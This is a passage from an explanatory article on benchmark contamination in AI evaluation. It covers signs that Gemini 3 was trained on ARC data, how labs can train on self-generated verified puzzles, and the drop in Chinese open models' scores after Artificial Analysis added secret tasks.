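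Developers can also train towards a benchmark. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or gave the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data, and the foundation believes that leading models were trained on material like its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. A lab can have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. Chollet had tried to rule out high scores gained through this kind of training, so the 98% on ARC-AGI-1 is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

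Secret questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis added many more secret tasks to its widely used index of model performance, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Those models may have been trained to suit the old tests. But many of the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so the drop may partly reflect a harder test.
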